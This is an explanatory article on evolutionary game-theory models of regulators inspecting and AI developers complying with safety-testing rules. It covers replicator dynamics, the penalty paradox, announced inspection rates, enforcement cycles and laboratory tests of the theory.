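# Evolutionary Game Models of Regulators and AI Developers: What They Can and Cannot Say About Safety Compliance

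## The basic model: developers who comply or not, regulators who inspect or not

Evolutionary game models of regulation are mathematical models of how companies and regulators adjust to each other over time. Companies choose whether to follow a rule, and regulators choose whether to check. The models belong to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies situations where one party's outcome depends on what others do. Evolutionary models add the assumption that more successful choices spread and less successful ones become rarer. Researchers have built such models mostly for pollution control and industrial safety. Since about 2020, some have also used them to study whether companies that build AI systems will invest in safety, and what a regulator could do about it.

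Much of this work builds on one small game between one type of company and one type of regulator, each with two choices. Five numbers are enough to specify the game.

### The payoff table

Suppose a law requires AI developers to test each new system for dangerous abilities before release. A developer can comply or violate. Testing takes staff and computing time, and may delay release by some months. The compliance cost, c, is everything the developer gives up by complying instead of violating. The regulator can inspect or not, and k is its inspection cost.

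The detection probability, d, is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists, so d is 1 for a perfect inspection and 0.5 for one that misses half of all violations. When an inspection finds a violation, the developer loses the fine, F, and the regulator gains the catch reward, R. F also includes anything else the developer loses at that moment, such as the profit from the violation. R can be money, if the regulator keeps the fines, but it can also be a larger budget or a better reputation.

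Each cell of the table gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −c, −k | −c, 0 |
| Developer violates | −d·F, d·R − k | 0, 0 |

The entry −d·F is an average: a violator under inspection loses F with probability d and nothing otherwise.

In the interesting case, d·F is larger than c and d·R is larger than k, and no cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the regulator inspects, the developer does better to comply. Once the developer complies, inspection wastes money and the regulator does better to stop. The developer then does better to violate, which makes inspection worthwhile again. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, treat this clash of interests as the defining feature of an inspection game.

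The table leaves out the developer's revenue and the harm that an unsafe system might do to the public. Revenue that the developer earns whether or not it complies doesn't affect its choice, because only the difference between its two options matters. Public harm cancels out in the same way if an accident would hurt the regulator equally whether or not it had inspected. Harm affects the regulator's choice only to the extent that catching a violation prevents it, and the modeller has to include that prevented harm in R.

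### From payoffs to change over time

Traditional game theory assumes that players know the whole table and reason their way to the best choice. Evolutionary models assume bounded rationality, meaning that players have limited information and limited ability to calculate. Players find the best strategy "through trial and error" (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *The Relationship among Government, Enterprise, and Public in Environmental Governance*). For example, a developer notices that a competitor skipped the tests and is doing well, so it skips them too.

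The model follows this process by tracking two population shares. The compliance share, x, is the fraction of developers that comply, so if 20 out of 100 comply, x = 0.2. The inspection share, y, is the fraction of regulators that inspect. If there is only one regulator, y has to mean how often that regulator inspects. This is a real change in meaning, because a lone regulator has no peers to copy.

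Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The name comes from biology, but Kolokoltsov and his co-authors derive the equation from copying alone. At any moment, a fixed fraction of people reconsider their strategy, and each of them meets one other person at random. If the other person uses a different strategy and earned more, the one reconsidering switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

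Only meetings between a complier and a violator can change anything, and the frequency of those meetings is proportional to x(1−x). The speed of change is therefore x(1−x) multiplied by the payoff gap between complying and violating. A complier always gets −c. A violator meets an inspection with probability y and so expects −y·d·F. The gap is y·d·F − c. On the other side, a regulator that inspects pays k and finds a violator with probability 1−x, so its expected gain over a regulator that does nothing is (1−x)·d·R − k. This gives the system:

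dx/dt = x(1−x)(y·d·F − c)

dy/dt = y(1−y)((1−x)·d·R − k)

Here dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the compliance share and the inspection share change, and a negative rate means the share is falling. Compliance spreads when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of complying, and inspection spreads when there are enough violators to make it worthwhile.

The factor x(1−x) in these equations is zero when nobody complies, because there is then nobody to copy. Under pure copying, a safety practice that no developer follows can never get started, however profitable it would be. Modellers often avoid this by letting players occasionally switch at random. Time in the model also has no calendar unit. The version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues includes an extra factor for how many people reconsider and how strongly they react to a difference in payoffs. The system above sets that factor to one for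 both groups, which assumes that developers and regulators learn at the same speed.

### One step by hand

In *An Evolutionary Game Model for Industrial Pollution Management under Two Punishment Mechanisms*, Wang and Shi (2019) used a version of this model to study Chinese firms and the local governments that supervise them. Their equations are the two above with perfect detection (d = 1) and the fine going to the government (R = F). Their main simulation uses assumed values that translate to c = 3.5, F = R = 4 and k = 1. These values are not measurements and have no currency unit.

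One of their runs starts with 20 percent of firms complying and 80 percent of governments inspecting, so x = 0.2 and y = 0.8. A violating firm expects to lose 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, while complying costs 3.5. Complying still leaves a firm 0.3 worse off, and multiplying −0.3 by x(1−x), which is 0.16, gives dx/dt = −0.048. Because 80 percent of firms are violating, a government that inspects gains 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average, at a cost of 1. Multiplying the net gain of 2.2 by y(1−y), which is also 0.16, gives dy/dt = 0.352.

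After a tenth of a time unit, the compliance share falls from 0.2 to about 0.195 and the inspection share rises from 0.8 to about 0.835. Compliance falls at first because, with these payoffs, it rises only when the inspection share is above 3.5/4, or 0.875. If we repeat the calculation, the inspection share passes that point on the third step, and compliance rises from then on. A computer does the same calculation with far smaller steps.

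### Rest points and stability

A rest point is a pair of shares at which neither share changes. Each of the four corners, where all firms do the same thing and all regulators do the same thing, is a rest point because nobody has anyone different to copy. There can also be an interior equilibrium, where only some firms comply and only some regulators inspect. It exists when, at some such mixture, complying and violating have equal payoffs for firms, and inspecting and not inspecting have equal payoffs for regulators.

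In this literature, a rest point is usually called evolutionarily stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. The biologists' original concept was a little different. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, defines an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that a whole population can play and still resist invasion by a small group of mutants playing something else. Papers on regulation tend to use the biologists' term but test for the first property, by calculating whether small deviations grow or shrink.

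Full compliance fails this test in the basic model, however large the fine. When every developer complies, inspections cost k and catch nobody, so regulators stop inspecting one after another. Once the share of regulators who inspect falls below c/(d·F), a developer that violates does better than those that comply, and others copy it.

Two corners can be stable, and in both of them every firm violates. If d·R is less than k, inspecting does not pay even when all firms violate, so the system settles where nobody inspects and nobody complies. If inspecting does pay but d·F is less than c, all regulators inspect and all firms still violate, because the penalty costs them less than complying. Wang and Shi produce this second outcome by raising the benefit of polluting, which moves c from 3.5 to 4.5, just above the fine of 4. When neither condition holds, no corner is stable and only the interior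 equilibrium remains. Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) gives a general result for games between two separate populations that rules out a return to that point as well, which is why simulated enforcement and violation tend to cycle.

### Where the parts come from

The payoff table comes from research on arms control. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In Dresher's game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect, and the other side can count the inspections and choose when to violate the agreement. Later in the 1960s, Michael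 Maschler generalised the game by dropping the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. He also studied an inspector who can commit to a plan in advance, which improves the inspector's position. By the time Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) surveyed the subject in *Inspection Games*, it had become a special area of game theory with uses well outside disarmament.

The idea that an offender weighs a gain against an expected penalty owes most to the economist Gary Becker. In a 1968 article on crime and punishment, Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk that depends on both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. The product d·F in the table is the simplest form of that expected penalty.

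The equations of change came from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability to a wide audience in 1973, to explain why animals so often settle fights by display instead of injury. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied the differential equation in 1978. According to Sandholm, economists at first stayed close to the biological interpretation, in which genes fix each player's behaviour, and then saw that the same equation also describes people who imitate successful opponents. This second interpretation is the main reason the method is useful for studying companies.

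Researchers on environmental regulation combined these ideas. Many of them wrote about China, where many local governments supervise many firms, so a model with two populations is plausible. Others applied the same approach to safety inspection in Chinese coal mines. The papers by Wang and Shi and by Chen and colleagues appeared in the same journal within six weeks of each other in 2019. Chen's group added the public as a third player that can report polluters.

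Researchers applied the approach to AI almost immediately. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) summarises a 2020 model by Han and three co-authors, in which development teams race towards a prize and can speed up by skipping safety precautions. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) added regulators and users as separate populations. They argue for the method on the grounds that most debate about AI rules is qualitative and yields no formal predictions, whereas an evolutionary game can produce them.

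### Four kinds of claim

"Prediction" covers a good deal here. A model of this type can support four different claims, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim these models can support is that an outcome is possible. That requires only coherent assumptions and correct algebra, but the result can still be useful. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add social disapproval to their inspection game and let it weaken as violation becomes common. Lowering the fine then does little harm until it reaches a critical level, where violations jump, and restoring the original fine does not bring them back down. Few regulators would guess that from the payoff table. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that showing how something could happen is most interesting when nobody knew whether it could. Showing how violations could occur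 under weak enforcement is less interesting, because people already knew they could.

A directional claim is about whether a change raises or lowers an outcome. In the equations above, a higher fine makes compliance more attractive at any given moment when some regulators are inspecting, whatever the other values are. Such a claim doesn't require measured costs, but it should hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions. It must also specify the time span, because a higher fine's immediate effect on compliance can differ from its effect after regulators have had time to respond.

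Claims about the size of an effect need calibration, which means setting the model's numbers from data. Even rough estimates would help a great deal. A developer's choice between complying and violating depends on the ratio c/(d·F), so it would be useful to know just whether compliance costs a tenth of the penalty or nine tenths. We can't learn even that from the values of 3.5 and 4, because they are assumed. Chen and colleagues looked for evidence about size in a separate regression on ten years of data from 30 Chinese provinces.

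The most ambitious claim is a forecast of what will happen. It needs all five numbers, the starting shares, the speed of adjustment, and some reason to believe that real companies change their behaviour as the equation assumes. Supporting that assumption requires validation, which means checking the model against behaviour that the modeller did not use to build it. Authors can easily make forecasts without this support. Wang and Shi, for example, conclude from simulated paths that form a closed loop that firms and governments will reach no certain strategies "in the real world", though the simulation used no real-world data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the general objection that modellers can produce nearly any result by adjusting the rule of change and the starting point. The problem is worse for AI because, as Han concedes, the data needed to estimate the risks and gains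 of cutting corners usually do not exist at an early stage of a technology.

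## Inspections and fines: what the equilibrium predicts

At the interior equilibrium of the basic model, neither side gains by switching, so y·d·F = c for developers and (1−x)·d·R = k for regulators. Rearranging these two conditions gives the equilibrium shares, with a star to distinguish them from the shares at any other moment:

y* = c/(d·F)

x* = 1 − k/(d·R)

Suppose that complying costs a developer 2, the fine is 8, an inspection costs 1, a regulator gains 4 from each violation it catches, and inspections never miss a violation (d = 1). Then y* = 2/8, so 25 percent of regulators inspect, and x* = 1 − 1/4, so 75 percent of developers comply. At these rates, a violator expects to lose a quarter of 8, or 2, which equals the cost of complying. A regulator that inspects finds a violation a quarter of the time and gains 1 on average, which covers the cost of the inspection. Developers' and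 regulators' payoffs can be in different units, because each formula uses only a ratio between two amounts on the same side.

The table shows what happens to the equilibrium when one number changes and the others keep their starting values.

| Change | Inspection share | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% |
| Fine rises from 8 to 16 | 12.5% | 75% |
| Compliance cost falls from 2 to 1 | 12.5% | 75% |
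| Detection probability falls from 1 to 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Inspection cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 25% | 87.5% |
| Catch reward rises from 4 to 8 | 25% | 87.5% |

In equilibrium, neither the fine nor the compliance cost affects how many developers comply. If safety tests cost half as much, a quarter of developers would still skip them, and the only lasting effect would be fewer inspections. Compliance depends on the regulator's payoffs and the detection rate. When inspections miss half of all violations, the share of violators doubles, because regulators need twice as many violators to make inspecting worthwhile. Regulators also inspect twice as often, because each inspection of a violator is half as likely to lead to a fine.

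The formulas apply only while both results lie between 0 and 1. Outside that range, the system settles at one of the two corners where every developer violates. In the example, a fine below 2 leads to the corner with full inspection, and a catch reward below 1 leads to the corner with no inspection, however large the fine is. Compliance also ends if the detection probability drops below 0.25 while the other starting values stay the same.

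The fine therefore has a threshold effect. No developer complies at a fine of 1.9, but 75 percent comply in equilibrium at 2.1 and at every higher fine.

### The penalty paradox

In the equilibrium, a heavier fine leads to less inspection, not to more compliance as most people expect. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this "penalty paradox" famous. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares a driver in a hurry, deciding whether to speed, with a walker deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. The driver is playing a game, because the police react to how people drive, while the walker is making a decision under risk, because the weather does not react to the choice. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing the driver's problem as if it were the walker's, and gave examples from regulation, economic sanctions and the theory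 of organisations.

In Becker's reasoning about expected penalties, the chance of getting caught is fixed. If the share of regulators who inspect stays at 25 percent, raising the fine from 8 to 16 raises a violator's expected loss from 2 to 4, while complying still costs 2. Compliance becomes the better choice and starts to spread.

But the chance of getting caught changes as regulators respond to compliance. When compliance rises above 75 percent, fewer than a quarter of inspections find a violation. An inspection then costs 1 and brings in less than 1 on average, so regulators inspect less. They keep cutting back while violators are that rare, and violators stay rare while the expected fine exceeds 2. Both pressures end only when the inspection share has fallen to 12.5 percent, which brings the expected fine back to 2, and compliance has returned to 75 percent. Whether a real population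 would settle at that point or keep circling it depends on how the two sides adjust.

In a mixed equilibrium, each side's behaviour has to keep the other side indifferent between its options. The share of developers who comply is therefore the share that makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good for regulators, and the size of the fine does not affect that comparison. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police.

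Economists were reluctant to accept this because it seemed to undermine the idea that incentives affect the people who face them. In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) answered that, when both sides move at the same time, the paradox holds only if the choice is between separate options, such as inspecting or not inspecting, and only for small enough changes in payoffs. The size of the change matters because the equilibrium switches at a fine of 2. Raising the fine from 8 to 16 does not change compliance, but raising it from 1 to 8 increases compliance from zero to 75 percent.

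A variation on the example shows why it also matters that the options are separate. Suppose a single regulator chooses how many inspections to carry out, and each one costs more than the last because the regulator uses its own staff first and then hires outside specialists. Suppose also that the cost of one more inspection is four times the share of developers inspected. At 25 percent inspection this cost is 1, as before, and 75 percent of developers comply. After the fine doubles, the regulator needs to inspect only 12.5 percent of developers. One more inspection then costs 0.5, so it is worth inspecting even if only one developer in eight violates. The heavier fine therefore raises compliance to 87.5 percent, because it lowers the cost of an additional inspection.

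Tsebelis defended the result over several years. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that the critique had held up against extensive commentary. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, then showed that the paradox also appears in a model where neither side has complete information about the other, and in a model with more than two strategies. This is consistent with Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, because their exception concerns choices along a continuous scale, not a longer list of separate options.

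Which version describes a particular regulator remains in dispute. The paradox is most plausible for an agency that decides case by case whether an inspection is worthwhile, pays about the same for each one and adjusts quickly to what it finds. Few agencies fit that description exactly, so an unchanged compliance share is better read as a limiting case than as a forecast. The weaker claim, that regulators will respond to a higher fine by inspecting less and so undo part of its effect, also holds in the version with rising costs.

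### Who receives the fine

In the worked example, a regulator gains 4 from a catch whether the developer pays 8 or 16. If the regulator keeps the fine instead, R equals F and the compliance formula becomes x* = 1 − k/(d·F). A fine of 8 then gives 87.5 percent compliance, and a fine of 16 gives 93.75 percent. Compliance rises because the larger fine makes each catch worth more, so regulators keep inspecting even when violators are rarer. The inspection rate still falls from 25 to 12.5 percent when the fine doubles.

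An intermediate case shows how much the prediction depends on this assumption. A regulator that keeps half of every fine gains 4 from a fine of 8, so it starts at the same equilibrium as a regulator with a fixed reward of 4, and an observer could not tell them apart from their inspection and compliance rates. Doubling the fine raises compliance from 75 to 87.5 percent under the regulator that keeps half, but does not change it under the one with the fixed reward.

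Models of pollution control disagree about fines partly for this reason. In Wang and Shi's model of Chinese industry, the local government receives the fine. Chang, Song and Yu (2020), in *Optimization of Financial Penalties for Environmental Pollution by Chinese Traditional Energy Enterprises*, object that agency staff decide whether to enforce the law and do not keep the fines. In their model, staff care about promotions and pay rises for good enforcement and about demotions for negligence. The share of firms that comply at equilibrium depends on those rewards and penalties and on the cost of enforcement, while the fine affects only how strictly the agency enforces. All firms comply if the agency's reward for strict enforcement exceeds the cost whatever the inspectors find, and if the fine exceeds the profit from polluting.

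Chang and colleagues conclude that excessive fines weaken enforcement, and they question the popular view that high fines can make up for a shortage of inspectors. Their formulas support that view more than the researchers acknowledge. When a higher fine weakens enforcement, the equilibrium compliance share does not fall, so an agency with too few inspectors can get the same compliance from fewer inspections.

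The two sides' payoffs are clearly connected in tax enforcement. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) applies the inspection game to tax evasion and argues that Tsebelis's result is misleading there because the payoffs are not independent. The connection need not be financial. A regulator that passes every fine on to the treasury may still gain more standing from a record fine than from a small one. R then rises with F, so a heavier fine raises compliance.

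### Announcing the inspection rate

So far, developers and regulators have acted without knowing what the other side would do. Suppose instead that a regulator announces it will inspect a random 26 percent of developers, and everyone believes it. A violator now expects to lose 0.26 × 8 = 2.08, while complying costs 2, so every developer complies. Violations fall from 25 percent to zero, with almost the same number of inspections as in the equilibrium.

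The announcement has this effect because the regulator no longer decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. In the original game, some developers had to violate, or regulators would have had no reason to inspect. A regulator that has bound itself to a rate will inspect even if every developer complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* contains the same result for an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector commits to the randomised schedule it would have used anyway, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other argument against the paradox is that it fails when the policymaker moves first.

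When the inspection rate is fixed, a higher fine can increase compliance. If a law sets the rate at 20 percent, a fine of 8 deters nobody, because the expected loss of 1.6 is less than the gain from not complying, but a fine of 11 raises the expected loss to 2.2 and deters everybody. If the regulator can choose and announce the rate, doubling the fine from 8 to 16 lets it cut the rate from 26 percent to 13 percent and still get full compliance.

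*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyzes a related case in which an institution such as a bank scores applicants, checks some of their claims, and publishes its audit rates before anyone applies. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught costs a further 2. With a 5 percent chance of detection, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. With a 40 percent chance, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The detection probability and the penalty affect this choice only through their product, as in Becker's account.

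Two complications from the same paper also apply to AI regulation. Developers differ, so an inspection rate just above 25 percent would not deter them all. A developer whose compliance cost is 3 instead of 2 would need a rate above 37.5 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best uniform audit rate can deter some people in a varied population and leave others cheating, so some remaining cheating does not prove that the audits have failed. Audits can also lead to false accusations. An institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. The basic inspection game cannot show this because its inspectors never accuse honest people.

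An announced inspection rate is hard to keep to. When everyone complies, inspecting 26 percent of developers costs the regulator 0.26 per developer and catches nobody. Once developers believe the announcement, the regulator can save that money by quietly inspecting less. Something has to prevent this, such as a statutory minimum number of inspections with a budget to pay for them, or a duty to publish how many took place. A regulator judged on how many violators it catches also needs such a constraint, because full compliance would leave it with none to report.

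Rewards for catching violators can backfire when the regulator announces its inspection rate. Suppose the regulator also counts the harm from each violation as a loss of 1.5. This loss made no difference in the original table, because a single inspection did not change what the developer had already decided, but it matters when the regulator chooses a rate to announce. If the regulator announces slightly more than 25 percent, everyone complies and it pays about 0.25 per developer for inspections. If it announces slightly less, everyone violates, and it gains 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.75 per developer from its catches but loses 1.5 from the harm. The total is −0.75, which is worse than −0.25, so the regulator prefers compliance.

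If the catch reward doubles to 8, announcing an inspection rate slightly below 25 percent brings in about 0.25 × (8 − 1) = 1.75, or 0.25 after subtracting the harm. The regulator then does better when every developer breaks the rule. In the game without announcements, the same increase raised compliance from 75 to 87.5 percent. Tsebelis's advice to change the payoffs of the police can therefore work for an agency that decides case by case but fail for one that sets its inspection policy in advance.

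### Repeated dealings and more players

In a debate published by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued that a model of a single encounter is wrong because police and public meet repeatedly. Ordeshook objected that two players are too few and accused Tsebelis of technical errors.

Bianco argues that repeated encounters make bargains possible. The potential offender promises to obey the law for as long as the inspector stays away, and both sides save the cost of inspections and punishment. Higher penalties can then reduce crime because they lower the number of repeated encounters needed for such a bargain to hold. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes this argument but sides with Tsebelis's reply that these bargains are realistic only in small towns with few police officers.

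That reply is weaker for AI than for street crime. A regulator of the most advanced AI systems deals with a handful of companies over many years, which is much closer to the small town. But in the worked example, a developer has no reason to accept the bargain. Its average payoff in the equilibrium is −2, because the compliance cost equals the expected fine for violating. Under the bargain it always complies and also gets −2. It gains only if inspections burden even developers that comply, for instance by taking up engineers' time or delaying a release. The regulator would also need some way to learn about violations without inspecting, such as reports from employees.

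Adding players makes the results harder to predict. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, studies inspection games where an inspector faces two parties who may be colluding, and finds that a higher penalty on one party can increase violations. The effect of a fine on an AI developer might similarly depend on what its auditor or business customer stands to lose, but a model with one developer and one regulator includes neither.

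### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments can test the penalty paradox directly, because the experimenter sets every payoff. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) introduced a design to test whether heavier punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. Rauhut and Junker report two experiments on the same hypothesis with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig.

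Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to be a potential thief or an inspector for 30 rounds. They played each round in a new group of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to reveal what one of the two had done, and received 10 points for uncovering a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low fine and the other with the high fine, so that practice alone could not explain a difference.

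In the basic model's terms, c = 5, k = 5, R = 10 and d = 1. The equilibrium theft rate is 5/10, or 50 percent, under both fines. The equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6, or 83 percent, under the low fine and 5/25, or 20 percent, under the high one. The observed figures below are ranges containing the middle half of the round averages.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
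|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 6, first experiment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Fine of 6, second experiment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Fine of 25, first experiment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Fine of 25, second experiment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the fine was high, as Tsebelis argued they would. But using the midpoint of each range, inspection fell by only about 10 to 17 percentage points, not the 63 the equilibrium predicts. Theft fell by about 20 points, although the equilibrium predicts no change. So the heavier fine deterred theft, and inspectors did not cut inspections nearly enough to cancel its effect.

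Participants also made choices that lowered their expected earnings, sometimes by stealing and sometimes by not stealing. Under the low fine in the first experiment, a thief gained 5 points for certain and had a roughly 52 percent chance of losing 6, an average loss of about 3. Stealing clearly paid, yet about four in ten decisions were honest. A moral objection to stealing could explain those decisions, but not the thefts under the high fine, which still made up about four in ten decisions even though a thief lost about 9 points on average for a gain of 5.

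*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people caught violating with bonuses for people found complying. Standard theory predicts that fines increase compliance and bonuses reduce it. In the worked example, if the regulator has to pay a bonus of 2, an inspection that finds a complying developer costs it 3 instead of 1. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more developers violate, so equilibrium compliance falls from 75 to 50 percent. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

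Who pays the bonus matters as much as who receives the fine. If a third party pays it, the regulator's payoffs don't change, so equilibrium compliance doesn't change either. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a revision of Tsebelis's game that draws on studies of offending in the United Kingdom, concludes that incentives for law-abiding people reduce crime more reliably than heavier punishment.

In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives more than the equilibrium predicts. Companies might do the same, because a developer can read the fine in the statute but has to infer the inspection rate from its own experience and what it hears about competitors. The Leipzig participants also had to infer the inspection rate, since they learned only what happened in their own group each round. But they were individuals playing for small sums, over 15 rounds per fine and without legal advice.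 Experienced companies and agencies might come closer to the equilibrium, but the experiments cannot show whether they would.

To explain their results, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who track how often they have met theft or inspection and choose the option with the highest expected payoff given that record, with some randomness mixed in. When randomness affected only the players' estimates of the other side's behaviour, no amount of it reproduced the observed pattern. When it affected the whole decision, the simulation matched the participants well at about 50 percent randomness. The researchers conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. They acknowledge that the result depends on the kind of randomness they chose. A random component that large also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. In simulations with no randomness, theft and inspection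 averaged out at the equilibrium values, but both rates swung widely around them for the whole run. Even a little randomness made the swings much smaller.

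## Cycles of enforcement and violation, and penalties that rise with violations

Under the replicator equation, the compliance share and the inspection share circle the equilibrium without reaching it, unless they start there. Several groups of modellers treat this cycling as a defect of fixed fines and propose fines that rise when more firms violate.

### Why the shares keep circling

In Wang and Shi's main example, with a fixed fine of 4, the equilibrium is 75 percent compliance and 87.5 percent inspection. Solving the equations for their run that starts with 20 percent compliance and 80 percent inspection gives these stages:

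1. Violators are common, so more governments inspect. Compliance slips to 19 percent before the inspection share passes 87.5 percent.
2. Complying now pays better than violating, so compliance rises. Inspection keeps spreading until compliance reaches 75 percent, by which time almost every government inspects.
3. Inspections now find too few violators to cover their cost, so governments cut back. Compliance still rises, to 99 percent, until the inspection share drops below 87.5 percent.
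4. Violating now pays better, so compliance falls. Inspection also keeps falling until compliance is back at 75 percent, when only 30 percent of governments inspect. Inspection then starts to pay again, and the loop repeats.

A run that starts with 80 percent compliance and 20 percent inspection follows a wider loop, with compliance moving between 12 and 99.9 percent. Neither loop shrinks over time.

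At every stage, one share is moving towards its equilibrium value while the other is moving away. In stage 2, for example, compliance rises towards 75 percent while inspection climbs further above 87.5 percent. Under the replicator equation, the two movements offset each other exactly. The following quantity makes this visible, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

H = R·[x*·ln x + (1−x*)·ln(1−x)] + F·[y*·ln y + (1−y*)·ln(1−y)]

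H is highest at the equilibrium and falls as either share moves away from it. The movement of x changes H at the rate d·F·R·(x*−x)(y−y*), and the movement of y changes it at the same rate with the opposite sign, so H stays constant over time. A population that starts away from the equilibrium has a lower H and therefore can never reach it. Instead, the population follows a closed loop along which H keeps its starting value.

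A similar calculation gives the average levels of inspection and compliance over a loop. The logarithm of the ratio of compliers to violators, x/(1−x), changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap between complying and violating, y·d·F − c. The ratio returns to its starting value after a full loop, so the payoff gap must average zero. Inspection therefore averages c/(d·F), its equilibrium value. The same reasoning applied to inspectors shows that compliance averages 1 − k/(d·R). Both of Wang and Shi's loops therefore average 75 percent compliance, although one is wider than the other.

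The penalty paradox thus holds even in a population that never settles. If the catch reward stays the same, a higher fixed fine does not change average compliance over complete loops. But an observer who watched only part of a loop in Wang and Shi's first run could see compliance climb from 19 to 99 percent, and might attribute the rise to whatever policy the government had introduced at the low point.

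### Other learning rules

The exact offsetting depends on the replicator equation. If the equation changes slightly, the offsetting is no longer exact. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A system dynamics model integrated evolutionary game theory and hybrid appraisal mechanisms*, point out that a tiny disturbance or a drift in the costs would break the closed loops. Depending on the change, the population then either settles down or swings more widely.

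John Maynard Smith proposed a version of the equation that divides each group's speed of change by its average payoff, so that groups adjust faster when they are doing badly. In the inspection game, this change alone makes the loops shrink. When few regulators inspect, violators do well, developers' average payoff is high, and compliance falls more slowly than under the original equation. When many regulators inspect, violators do badly and compliance recovers faster. These effects reverse but are weaker when compliance is high, because a complier's payoff doesn't depend on inspections. Regulators' adjustments shrink the loops in a similar way.

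This version requires positive payoffs, so the modeller has to add a baseline income for each group. Income that a developer earns regardless of its choice has no effect in the original equation, but here more of it makes the developer's average payoff vary less in relative terms, so the cycles take longer to die out.

Best-response learning, in which a fixed fraction of players reconsider at each moment and switch to whichever option currently has the higher payoff, also leads to the equilibrium. From Wang and Shi's first starting point, compliance falls to 12.5 percent and recovers, but its next two low points are 62 and 68 percent. Its high points drop from 77 to 76 percent, and the swings die out around 75 percent. Players who copy others are slow to reverse course when nearly everyone does the same thing, because there are few people doing something different to copy. Best-response learners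 don't rely on copying, so they reverse sooner and overshoot less. The swings also shrink if players who copy occasionally switch at random.

The opposite happens when all firms and regulators review their strategies on the same dates, at fixed intervals. At each review they respond to current payoffs, then follow the resulting trend until the next review. They keep moving in the old direction after the payoffs have changed, so each loop is wider than the last. With Wang and Shi's fixed fine, a small loop widens by about 20 percent per lap if reviews are 0.1 time units apart, and more than doubles if they are 0.5 units apart.

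Annual reviews could make swings widen in a real industry, but a widening swing in a simulation may be a numerical error. Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate the replicator equation, also moves in fixed steps. Shi and colleagues report using it with steps of a quarter of a month for versions of their model with added incentives. With their costs and penalty, the same method would make small loops in their basic model about two-thirds wider on each lap, although the equation itself keeps them the same size.

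### Cycles between police and drivers

In *System Dynamics Model For A Mixed Strategy Game Between Police and Driver*, Kim and Kim (1995) looked for the path to equilibrium in Tsebelis's speeding game. Their players respond to each other's record instead of copying other players. In each round, the driver chooses the option with the highest expected payoff given how often the police have patrolled so far, and the police choose in the same way. With the assumed payoffs, the driver speeds 25 percent of the time and the police patrol 50 percent of the time at equilibrium.

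The rates of enforcement and violation both swung widely through the first 1,000 rounds. Kim and Kim note that if one round stands for a day, reaching the equilibrium takes more than three years. The swings disappeared in runs of 10,000 rounds, but mainly because each new round made little difference to such a long record. When players forgot 10 percent of their memory, the swings never ended. A six-round delay in learning what the other side was doing made the swings longer and larger.

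Kim and Kim also raised the penalty. When the higher penalty applied from the start, average speeding did not change, as Tsebelis predicted. When it began at round 500, speeding stayed below 25 percent for about 250 rounds before returning. A politician could reasonably count that as a success, since voters may judge the policy over a shorter period. The police also patrolled more often on average than in equilibrium, so average behavior does not match the equilibrium under every learning rule.

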